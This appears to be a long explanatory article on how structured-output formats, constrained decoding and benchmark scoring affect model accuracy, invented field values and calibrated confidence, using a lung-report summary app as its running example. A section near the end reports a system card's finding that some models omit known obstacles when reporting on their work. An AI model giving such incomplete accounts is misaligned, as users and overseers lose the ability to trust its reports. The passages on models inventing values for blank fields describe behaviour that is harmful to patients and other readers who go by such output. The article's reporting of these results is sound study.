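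For the six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the problems by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. The researchers found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the request alone was enough.

Enforcing the format raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, while accuracy fell from 57.3 to 55.7 percent. A developer who tracked only whether the software could read the answers would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

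The four closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, mostly did better:

| Model | Average change when the prompt asks for a format | Average change when software also enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models | −0.9 to −6.6 points | −2.3 to −8.7 points |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
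| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The three newer closed models lost nothing on average when a format was only requested in the prompt. The −15.9 for GPT-5.4 nano comes from the formats other than JSON. With XML enforced, it sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder about solving the problem instead of a solution. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training covered enforced JSON but not the other formats. They caution that four models are too few to generalise from.

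The losses may occur partly because a format shortens the model's working. Seven in ten structured answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same question. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made them much shorter or much longer.

This suggests letting the model write freely first, then asking it to reformat the result. This two-step method recovered most of the lost accuracy, significantly improving it in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowering it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted answer also worked, but it lowered accuracy in 11 of the 72 comparisons. The two-step method requires two calls to the model and about twice as many tokens.

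Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. With the same prompt and format, enforcing the format maintained or improved accuracy in nearly all their tests, so they attribute the losses to the prompt and to having to reason inside JSON. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, as did the open-weight models in *The Format Tax*, so larger open-weight models may behave differently.

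A lung summary requires less reasoning than a maths competition, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simple extraction tasks. But the summary also has to explain things well, and formatting made the models' writing worse too. When GPT-5 nano had to write in LaTeX, a format for typeset documents, an AI judge's rating of its prose fell by 4.0 points, even with the markup removed. The loss was 0.5 points when the model wrote first and formatted afterwards.

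### A valid entry with the wrong content

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, May 2026) studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In its clearest test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. In one version the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other the software enforced the schema.

All the entries were valid in both versions, so a calendar app would have accepted every one. But only 48.0 percent were correct with the schema enforced, compared with 91.5 percent with the prompt alone. When asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model entered the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. The duration was the only mistake in 102 of the 104 faulty entries under the enforced schema.

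The drop is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, since the schema must have permitted a 30-minute meeting. If the prompts were identical and the schema also permitted every way of writing the correct entry, blocking tokens could only have made correct entries more likely. Something else probably differed. The enforced schema may have imposed spacing or a field order that the model would not otherwise have produced, which could have made it more likely to get the duration wrong.

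The size of the drop is specific to one small model and one task. In Ray's broader tests, enforcing a schema made two small models less accurate and a third more accurate. A large commercial model would probably make fewer errors of this kind, but a validity check would not catch them. For example, a lung summary with a follow-up in 60 months instead of 6 would still pass.

### What models enter when there is nothing to report

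The calendar requests contained all the facts the model needed. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what happens when the facts are missing. The study, from July 2026, gave thirteen models social media posts with the number of likes and replies but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know from the counts. They answered in three formats:

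- **Prose.** The model wrote two to four sentences and could simply say that it had no information.
- **A schema with escape values.** The model could enter "insufficient evidence" or null in every field.
- **A schema without escape values.** The model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name several themes, and quote a typical reaction.

Software scored the two schema versions by checking whether the model had entered concrete values, which it could only have invented. An AI judge scored the prose. Each percentage below is based on 40 answers, except those for Claude Opus 4.8 in the two schema versions, which are based on 53 each.

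| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | Schema with escape values | Schema without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused every time) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

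The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5. In prose, it invented a reaction once in 40 trials. When the schema gave it no way to answer "insufficient evidence", it invented one every time, for example by reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had never seen. With 40 trials, the true rates could be as high as 13 percent in prose and as low as 91 percent with the required fields.

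*PhantomFill* attributes the invented reactions to the schema itself, an explanation that fits GPT-5.5 much better than most of the other models. Seven of the nine open-weight models invented reactions in at least 88 percent of their prose answers, so a schema could not raise their rates much. Sonnet did slightly better with a schema than without one.

Haiku and Opus often did not fill in the required form, and usually replied with prose explaining why they could not do so honestly. Software that expects JSON would treat such a reply as a failure. An error message is inconvenient for a patient, but safer than a summary with an invented reaction or scan date.

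Usman repeated the test with 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with escape values, and something in every ticket without them. The type of field made a large difference:

| Required field | Tickets in which GPT-5.5 invented the content (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment, from a closed list | 20 |
| Main complaints, as a list with a minimum length | 3 |
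| Representative quotation, as free text | 0 |

In the free-text field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available. The closed list did not allow such a caveat, so the model picked an emotion, such as "frustrated" for a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts. Developers like closed lists because they keep entries short and uniform, but they also prevent a model from qualifying its answer.

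The Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. Sonnet refused to make up a customer's words, though it had made up the mood of a crowd in 90 percent of trials. A model's behavior on one form therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior on another, so a developer of medical summaries would have to test the model on medical reports.

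The posts and tickets were artificial and in English. Usman tested GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Both companies have released newer models since, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on them.

### Instructions and unused escape values

Telling a model not to guess may not prevent inventions when a schema is required. In an earlier version of Usman's task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut inventions in prose from 39 to 4 percent. With the required schema, the same instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though it eliminated inventions in one open-weight model, Phi-4. Usman ran only ten trials per model, but the failures are a good reason not to rely on an instruction alone.

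Text inside the schema can also interfere with the prompt. Lin gave models correct category definitions in the prompt and wrong ones in the schema's field descriptions. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100 to 73 percent, and Haiku 4.5's fell from 53 to 7 percent. A developer who adds "do not guess" to the prompt should therefore also check the field descriptions for instructions to give a best estimate.

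Escape values worked well for GPT-5.5 and Opus but rarely for the open-weight models. To check whether the open-weight models had merely failed to follow the schema, Usman enforced it on five of them, with "insufficient evidence" among the permitted entries. In about 200 trials, none of the five used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, the fields where it mattered most. They used it 12 times for how controversial the post was, so they were able to produce the phrase.

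*Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, August 2026) found the same weakness in a different task. Three small Qwen3 models were given requests, each with a list of ten software tools, and had to name the right tool, or "None" if no tool fitted. When software restricted the smallest model's answers to the ten tool names and "None", the model correctly chose "None" for 35.5 percent of the English requests that no tool fitted, down from 65.0 percent without the restriction. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the share fell from 57.0 to 48.2 percent.

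The restriction also made all three models better at picking the right tool when there was one. It seems to have made them more likely to name a tool whether or not one fits, which helps when one does and hurts when none does. This harm is not inevitable, since in Korean the largest model was about as good at choosing "None" with the restriction as without it.

Janghoon Lee also looked at how much probability the blocking removed. When it removed up to about half, the amount made no visible difference to whether the model lost a correct "None". Above that, the losses rose steeply. In the three-token example above, blocking removes 90 percent of the probability, so software that recorded this figure could flag the entry for checking even though it looks normal. The analysis was exploratory and covered only small models, so the threshold may not apply to larger ones.

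### "No" and "not mentioned"

A model that uses an escape value such as "not mentioned" still has to decide when that value applies. If a radiologist's report describes one spot and nothing else, the model could enter "none" or "not mentioned" under "other findings". A patient would take "none" to mean that the radiologist looked for other problems and found none, which may go beyond what is in the report.

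*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) shows how unstable this distinction can be. A small version of GPT-5.4 read 6,500 hospital discharge summaries and filled in 17 fields, such as whether the patient had cognitive impairment, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin repeated the extraction with three prompts that worded the same task differently and counted how often the results disagreed.

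Only 1.9 percent of the disagreements were between "yes" and "no", while 68.6 percent were between "no" and "not documented". The wording of the prompt rarely reversed a finding, but it often determined whether something the notes didn't mention was recorded as "no" or "not documented". Murin had no correct answers to compare the entries with, so the figures measure the consistency of the extraction, not its accuracy.

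Merging "no" and "not documented" would remove most of the disagreement. That may be acceptable for a hospital that only wants to count confirmed cases, but it would be a mistake for a patient, because a condition that was ruled out and one that isn't mentioned in the report can call for different questions at the next appointment.

### How benchmarks score a blank

Developers often choose a model by its benchmark score, which can fail to reflect invented entries. Suppose a set of forms has 100 fields, 20 of which are blank in the source. One model copies the 80 real values correctly and leaves the rest blank. Another copies the same 80 but invents values for the other 20. A benchmark that scores only the fields with real values gives both models 100 percent. A benchmark that scores all 100 fields, counting a correct blank as a right answer, gives the first model 100 percent and the second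 80 percent.

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both called *ExtractBench*, score blanks. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a value, an explicit null and a missing field. They count an omission when the output lacks a field whose value is in the document, and a hallucination (an invented statement) when the model supplies a value where the document has none. They also report that for one type of document, 90 percent of the outputs were valid but only 12.5 percent of the content passed.

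*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) also gives credit for a correct null, but it treats a missing field as if the model had entered null. It scores an ordinary field as right or wrong, so leaving out a date that the document contains lowers the score as much as entering the wrong date. On fields that have a value, a model would therefore lose nothing by guessing whenever it is unsure. That may be reasonable for a company processing invoices, but for the lung patient, "not known" would probably lead to a phone call, while a wrong date could lead to a missed scan.

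*RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests how well models read Indian prescriptions. It counts invented details in three tiers of severity, with invented medicines in the most serious tier because they can directly harm a patient. A single average would hide the difference between an invented medicine and a harmless slip in a less important field.

Capable models still invent entries for blank fields. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), a test on handwritten medical forms, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best but still filled in 7 percent of the empty fields. If a form has ten empty fields and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one invented entry is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent.

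### Rewriting the lung schema

Suppose the radiologist's report says only: "6 mm nodule in the right lung. Follow-up imaging recommended." It gives no date for the next scan, doesn't say whether the spot is likely to be harmless, and mentions no other findings. A developer who wants short, uniform summaries might write this schema:

| Field, in order of generation | Permitted entries | Possible result |
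|---|---|---|
| How sure about the next scan | high, medium, low | high |
| Meaning of the spot | harmless, serious | harmless |
| Other findings | yes, no | no |
| Months until the next scan | a whole number | 12 |

Every entry is valid, but the report supports none of them. The model also has to rate its confidence in the date before it has produced one. A better schema lets the model report what is missing:

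| Field, in order of generation | Permitted entries | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Report's words on follow-up | an exact quotation, or null | "Follow-up imaging recommended." |
| Months until the next scan | a whole number, or null | null |
| Reason for a missing date | not in the report, unclear in the report, or null | not in the report |
| Other findings | described, ruled out, not mentioned | not mentioned |
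| Meaning of the spot | harmless, serious, report does not say | report does not say |
| How sure about the next scan | high, medium, low, insufficient evidence | insufficient evidence |

The quotation comes first so that the relevant sentence is already in the text when the model generates the date. Each closed list now has an entry for missing information, and "other findings" distinguishes reports that rule out other findings from reports that don't mention them. The app should turn the entries into plain sentences, because few patients would understand "null". It could display: "The report recommends another scan but gives no date. Ask your clinic for a date."

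Developers could also let the model leave out fields it cannot fill. dottxt's *Optional Fields*, a guide from a company that makes constrained-decoding software, warns that if every field is optional, the developer's program can't count on any of them being there. It recommends a required core with optional extras. Some systems do not permit optional fields. The programmer Simon Willison noted that when OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in 2024, developers had to mark every field as required. OpenAI provided a separate refusal message for unsafe requests, but not for missing facts. In such a system, the developer has to include "not known" among the permitted entries.

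For the date of the next scan, a required field that accepts null is better than an optional one, because a blank field is easier to notice than a missing one.

The new schema permits an honest answer but does not ensure one. To see whether a model uses the escape values correctly, a developer could take reports that state a follow-up date, make copies with the date deleted, and run both sets through the system. This would show whether the model invents a date when none is given and whether it enters null even when the date is there. *PhantomFill* included similar controls, and when the call transcripts were present, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field correctly.

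Repeating the extraction is a weaker check. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a plan for a study of prostate cancer scans, requires null for anything the patient's notes don't mention. Its researchers will repeat the extraction for a tenth of the patients, once with the same model and once with a second one. Disagreements between the runs will point to unstable entries, but the comparison won't reveal a wrong guess that both models make.

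The new schema also does not stop the model from entering a wrong value where a right one exists. If the figure in the report is 6 months and the model enters 12, the schema accepts the entry. *When JSON Is Not Enough* recommends a separate program that checks the content before anything acts on it. For the lung summary, the program could check that the quotation appears word for word in the report and that the number of months appears in the quotation. It would catch an invented date, but not a real quotation about a different scan.

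## Where do a model's statements of uncertainty come from, and are they accurate?

A developer can fill in the "how sure" field in the lung summary by reading the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, asking the model how confident it is, or running the same request several times and counting how often the answers agree. None of these methods directly measures whether the answer is true.

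### Token probabilities

A developer can record the probability a model assigns to each token in its answer and average the logarithms of these probabilities. The result measures how likely the model was, per token, to produce those exact words. It is most useful when the whole answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no".

In a longer entry, the average token probability can be high even when the model gave a low probability to the one token that matters. Suppose a summary reads "Have a repeat scan of the chest in 12 months", with one token per word. If the model gave "12" a probability of 0.30 and each of the other nine words 0.99, the average (a geometric mean) is still 0.88.

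The score can also be too low because the same meaning can be worded in many ways, as Goh and Mueller (2026) point out in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*. A model might always give the same interval but split the probability between "12 months", "one year" and "a year", so each phrase gets a low score.

Constrained decoding also distorts a model's probabilities. In the earlier example where the pasted page did not mention a repeat scan, blocking tokens raised the probability of "no" from 7 to 70 percent. Software that reads the probability after blocking would report 70 percent confidence in a guess, so it should use the probability from before blocking.

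Some developers can't use this method because Anthropic's models and some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google do not provide their token probabilities.

Training affects the probabilities too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on large amounts of text, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. The models the public uses have usually been through that later stage.

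### Asking the model

In the "how sure" field, the model states its own confidence, which is the simplest method. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Goh and Mueller cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that found stated confidence surprisingly good at detecting errors.

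But a multiple-choice question has one answer from a short list, while a summary makes many claims that may not be equally reliable. The model also generates its stated confidence as text, and the same misreading can affect both the summary and the confidence. If the model misreads "6 months" as "60 months", it may well report high confidence in 60.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Asking the same question several times can expose a guess that looks like a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with instructions to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

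This method fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. At least five of the trials therefore gave the same wrong answer.

Agreement also depends on the software's settings. If the software always picks the most probable token, ten runs will produce nearly identical text whether or not the model is guessing. Answers written as sentences must also be grouped by meaning before they are counted, so that "one year" and "12 months" count as agreement. Ten runs also cost about ten times as much as one.

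### Measuring calibration error

A developer can check any of these figures against a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

Calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − stated confidence|

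The vertical bars mean that the size of the gap counts but not its direction. With invented figures for the scan date in 100 lung summaries, the calculation looks like this:

| Stated confidence | Summaries | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |

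The calibration error is 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 points. The model's average confidence is 76 percent and it gets 66 percent right, a difference of 10 points. The calibration error is larger because slight underconfidence in the bottom group does not cancel out overconfidence in the other two. The gap in the bottom group comes from a single summary and could easily be chance, so a reliable estimate needs many more answers.

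### Calibrated but unable to pick out the errors

A model can have a calibration error of zero and still give readers no help in finding its mistakes. Suppose three models each get the scan date right in 80 of 100 summaries:

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every summary | 0 points | 0.5 |
| B | 95% on 80 summaries (76 correct), 20% on the other 20 (4 correct) | 0 points | 0.875 |
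| C | 99% on the same 80 as B, 90% on the same 20 | 17.2 points | 0.875 |

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

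Model A is perfectly calibrated, but the patient sees "80%" on good and bad summaries alike. Model B is just as well calibrated and also shows which 20 summaries need checking. Model C separates good summaries from bad as well as B does, but its numbers are misleading, because only a fifth of the summaries with a reassuring "90%" label are correct.

A developer can fix C by checking its past results and relabelling "90%" as "20%", but relabelling cannot fix A, because A gives every summary the same figure. A low calibration error alone therefore does not show that a confidence figure is useful.

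### Scores for single fields

In a structured output, each field can have its own confidence score, instead of one score for the whole answer. Goh and Mueller describe CONSTRUCT, a tool for this from their company, Cleanlab. It gives a language model the source document, the schema and the finished output, and asks the model to look for mistakes.

The tool makes five separate requests:

- One asks the model to argue that the output is wrong and then to score the whole output.
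- Two ask for a rating of every field, one as a number from 0 to 100 and the other as a label from "certain" to "likely incorrect".
- Two ask for a list of suspect fields and then an overall rating. A field on the list gets 0.1, and any other field gets 0.9.

A field's score is the average of its four values. Suppose the scan date in a lung summary gets 20 out of 100, is labeled "uncertain" (worth 0.25), and appears on one of the two lists of suspect fields. Its score is (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 4, or about 0.36.

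An ordinary average of a document's field scores would hide one bad field. If four fields score 0.95 and the date scores 0.05, the average is 0.77. CONSTRUCT's document score is therefore partly based on the harmonic mean, which gives low values more weight and is 0.21 in this example.

Scores for individual fields are valuable because a reviewer who knows only that a form probably contains an error still has to check every field. Long forms often contain at least one error, even when most fields are right. In one of Goh and Mueller's tests, GPT-5 had to find up to 56 kinds of personal information in each text. It got 97.9 percent of the fields right, but it got every field right in only 46 percent of the texts.

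Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on five models' outputs for four sets of documents. Its document scores had a higher AUROC than token probabilities or a single AI judge in every comparison. For single fields, it did better than both a judge that rated all fields at once and one that rated each separately. CONSTRUCT used GPT-4.1 mini to do the checking, so a small, cheap model can help find errors made by larger ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

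The prompts may partly explain the margin over the AI judges. Goh and Mueller told those judges to consider qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. A judge told only to look for errors might have narrowed the margin.

CONSTRUCT also misses some errors. In one example, a model extracted personal details from a message about a "sex education seminar". It entered "sex" as the person's sex and "NE Northeast" instead of "Northeast" as a compass direction. CONSTRUCT gave the first mistake a score of 0.05 but the second 0.75, so a developer who sent only fields scoring below 0.5 to a reviewer would have missed the second.

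Goh and Mueller designed the scores to rank outputs, not to be calibrated, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that a field is right nine times in ten. A hospital could use the scores without showing them to patients, for example by sending low-scoring summaries to staff or replacing a doubtful date with "Check the date in your report".

### Why models guess

All these methods try to detect guesses after the model has made them. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, ask why models guess.

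Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that every language model will make false statements for some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that such errors are not inevitable, since a system could answer from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise say "I don't know". Such a system would be very limited, but it shows that a model does not have to guess when it lacks an answer.

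Later training should teach models to admit when they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

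This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. For a model that is 60 percent confident, the choice changes as the penalty rises:

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
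| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Ordinary scoring deducts nothing for a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answers like "I don't know", while the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests may therefore also be training it to guess.

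They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question. For the lung summary, a developer could set the threshold by comparing the harm of a wrong scan date with the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, and leaving the date blank does neither harm nor good, the model should give a date only when it is more than 90 percent sure. This works only if the model's confidence is accurate, so developers still need to measure calibration.

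Human raters may have encouraged overconfidence too. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that compared models at different stages of training. A preference for confident wording appeared after reinforcement learning based on human ratings. Both the raters and the reward models, which are programs that score answers during training, penalised expressions of uncertainty.

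### Guessing in late 2026

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also allows a model to decline a question. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model did not answer correctly for which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the others in late October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*

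The last column below assumes, for illustration, that every model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions, if 60 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | about 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | about 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 2 |

The rate does not measure how often a model is wrong overall, which also depends on how much the model knows. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives about six wrong answers, while one that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 11 percent of the rest gives about seven.

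These figures only partly fit the argument about test scores. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often and still does well on general rankings. It scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, second only to Claude Fable 5.2 with 65, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. But Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and guesses far less, so developers can evidently get high scores without a high rate of guessing.

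The test covers facts a model must recall from memory, whereas the lung patient gives it the report. A model that often guesses about obscure facts may still copy a date from a report correctly, so a developer would have to measure how often it guesses when a report is missing information. The schema would also have to allow "not known", since GPT-5.5 invented reactions mainly when it had no such option.

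### Obstacles that the model does not mention

A model can also mislead readers by leaving out what went wrong while it was working. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section titled "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

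When OpenAI introduced the models, it explained that the increase appeared in two tests with obstacles such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

OpenAI tested models on tasks they carry out for a user, and a short summary may not cause the same problem. But the "what was not checked" field in the lung summary depends on this kind of honesty. If the second page of the report fails to load and the model does not mention it, the field will be incomplete and the patient will have no reason to look for the missing page.

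The app can fill in part of this field without relying on the model, by comparing the number of pages the patient uploaded with the number it could read.

### How rewriting changes certainty

Some of the uncertainty in a summary comes from the source rather than the model. If a radiologist writes that a spot "may represent infection", an accurate summary has to keep the "may". Belem and colleagues tested whether models keep such words when they rewrite text.

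In one example, a chest X-ray report listed a chronic lung disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase named the disease as the cause. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the patient for a disease that the radiologist had only listed as a possibility.

The researchers gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They chose half of the radiology sentences for containing words such as "suggests". The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for a patient.

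GPT-5.4 mini then compared each original with its new version and judged which expressed more certainty. It did not know which was the original, and it judged each pair twice, with the order reversed. The table shows how often certainty changed in either direction:

| Model | Scientific paraphrase | News version | Radiology paraphrase | Simplified for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
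| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most models made statements more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. But with the radiology sentences, Llama weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

Journalistic style explains some of the changes in the news versions, where the models used verbs such as "discovered". But by the same measure, human-written news sentences about these findings differed in certainty from the originals in only 23.9 percent of cases. The comparison is rough, because the human writers may have had different information and aims.

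The exact percentages depend on a judgement that people also find difficult. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people judge a sample of 240 pairs, the participants agreed only weakly with one another. GPT-5.4 mini matched the group's average judgement better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable judge of a quality this vague.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7 percent of sentences, compared with Haiku's 74.8 percent. In the radiology paraphrases, the two were almost equal, at 27.4 and 29.1 percent. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate there, 11.1 percent, but it was also the model used to judge whether certainty had changed.

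Telling the models to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported reduced the changes. In the news task, the average fell from 64.3 to 41.9 percent. The models no longer strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, but many sentences were still too strong or too weak.

When Haiku paraphrased the radiology sentences once, it made 20 percent of them more certain. After it had paraphrased its own output four more times, the share was 40 percent. Something similar could happen if a hospital's AI simplifies a report, the patient asks a chatbot to shorten it, and a relative asks for the main point.

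Rates were much lower, at 2 to 5 percent of sentences, when the models worked on the findings section of a whole report, though Belem and colleagues have not validated this measure as thoroughly. But at Haiku's rate of 3.4 percent, a ten-sentence report would still have about a 29 percent chance of containing at least one change, if the changes were independent.

### Keeping the doubt in a simplified text

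A text can be simplified without removing its doubt, but a readability formula can rate it as easier to read when the doubt is removed. Under the Flesch-Kincaid formula, "The spot is possibly an infection" has a reading grade of 6.4. Deleting "possibly" lowers the grade to 2.9 but presents a suspected infection as a definite one. "The spot may be an infection" keeps the doubt and has the lowest grade of the three, 2.5.

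The lung summary also needs to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The model may be 99 percent likely to have copied the radiologist's opinion correctly, while the radiologist thinks an infection is only possible. With a single "how sure" field, the model could enter "high" because the copy is probably correct, and a patient could think the infection is certain.

Two fields would avoid this. One could show the radiologist's words about the diagnosis, such as "may represent infection", with a plain-language version beside them. The other could show how likely the summary is to match the report, using a score that the developer has checked against past summaries.

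To check whether doubt has been lost, developers can add a question such as "Is the radiologist sure that this is an infection?" to the comprehension test.

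## What do readers take a statement of uncertainty to mean?

A well-calibrated confidence label can still mislead a patient who reads it differently from how the developer meant it. Psychologists were studying this problem with words such as "likely" decades before anyone put confidence labels on AI-generated text.

### "Likely" means different numbers to different people

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 percent, "likely" above 66 percent, "unlikely" below 33 percent and "very unlikely" below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence,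 people estimated the intended probability and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit.

Only 3.1 percent of readers who did not see the IPCC's scale gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90 percent, as the scale defines it. The share was 6.0 percent among readers who could open the scale at any time by clicking a button. This test is strict, since a range from 85 to 99 percent fails it, but about a third of the readers without the scale put even the top of their range below 90 percent.

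Readers' estimates tend towards 50 percent. The public's average estimate for "very unlikely" was 41 percent, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). The wording of the sentences may explain part of the confusion, since one sentence in the Illinois study called it very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. A reader who missed the "not" would give a very different number.

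How readers interpret a probability word also depends on the subject. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people, mostly Australians, about sentences from US intelligence reports. On average, they took "likely" to mean 73 percent and "unlikely" to mean 29 percent. In an earlier study with climate sentences, the averages were 54 and 44 percent.

People interpret words such as "likely" differently but assume that everyone else understands them as they do. Budescu and colleagues call the result an "illusion of communication". A radiologist who writes that a spot is "likely benign" may mean a 95 percent chance, while the patient thinks of something closer to 60, and neither has reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

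Wintle and colleagues found that estimates for the negative term "unlikely" varied considerably more from person to person than estimates for "likely". In eight experiments with 4,150 people, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that readers thought scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one with "a small probability" (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). If the same holds in medicine, "cancer is unlikely" could suggest more disagreement among doctors than "there is a small chance of cancer".

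### Printing the number beside the word

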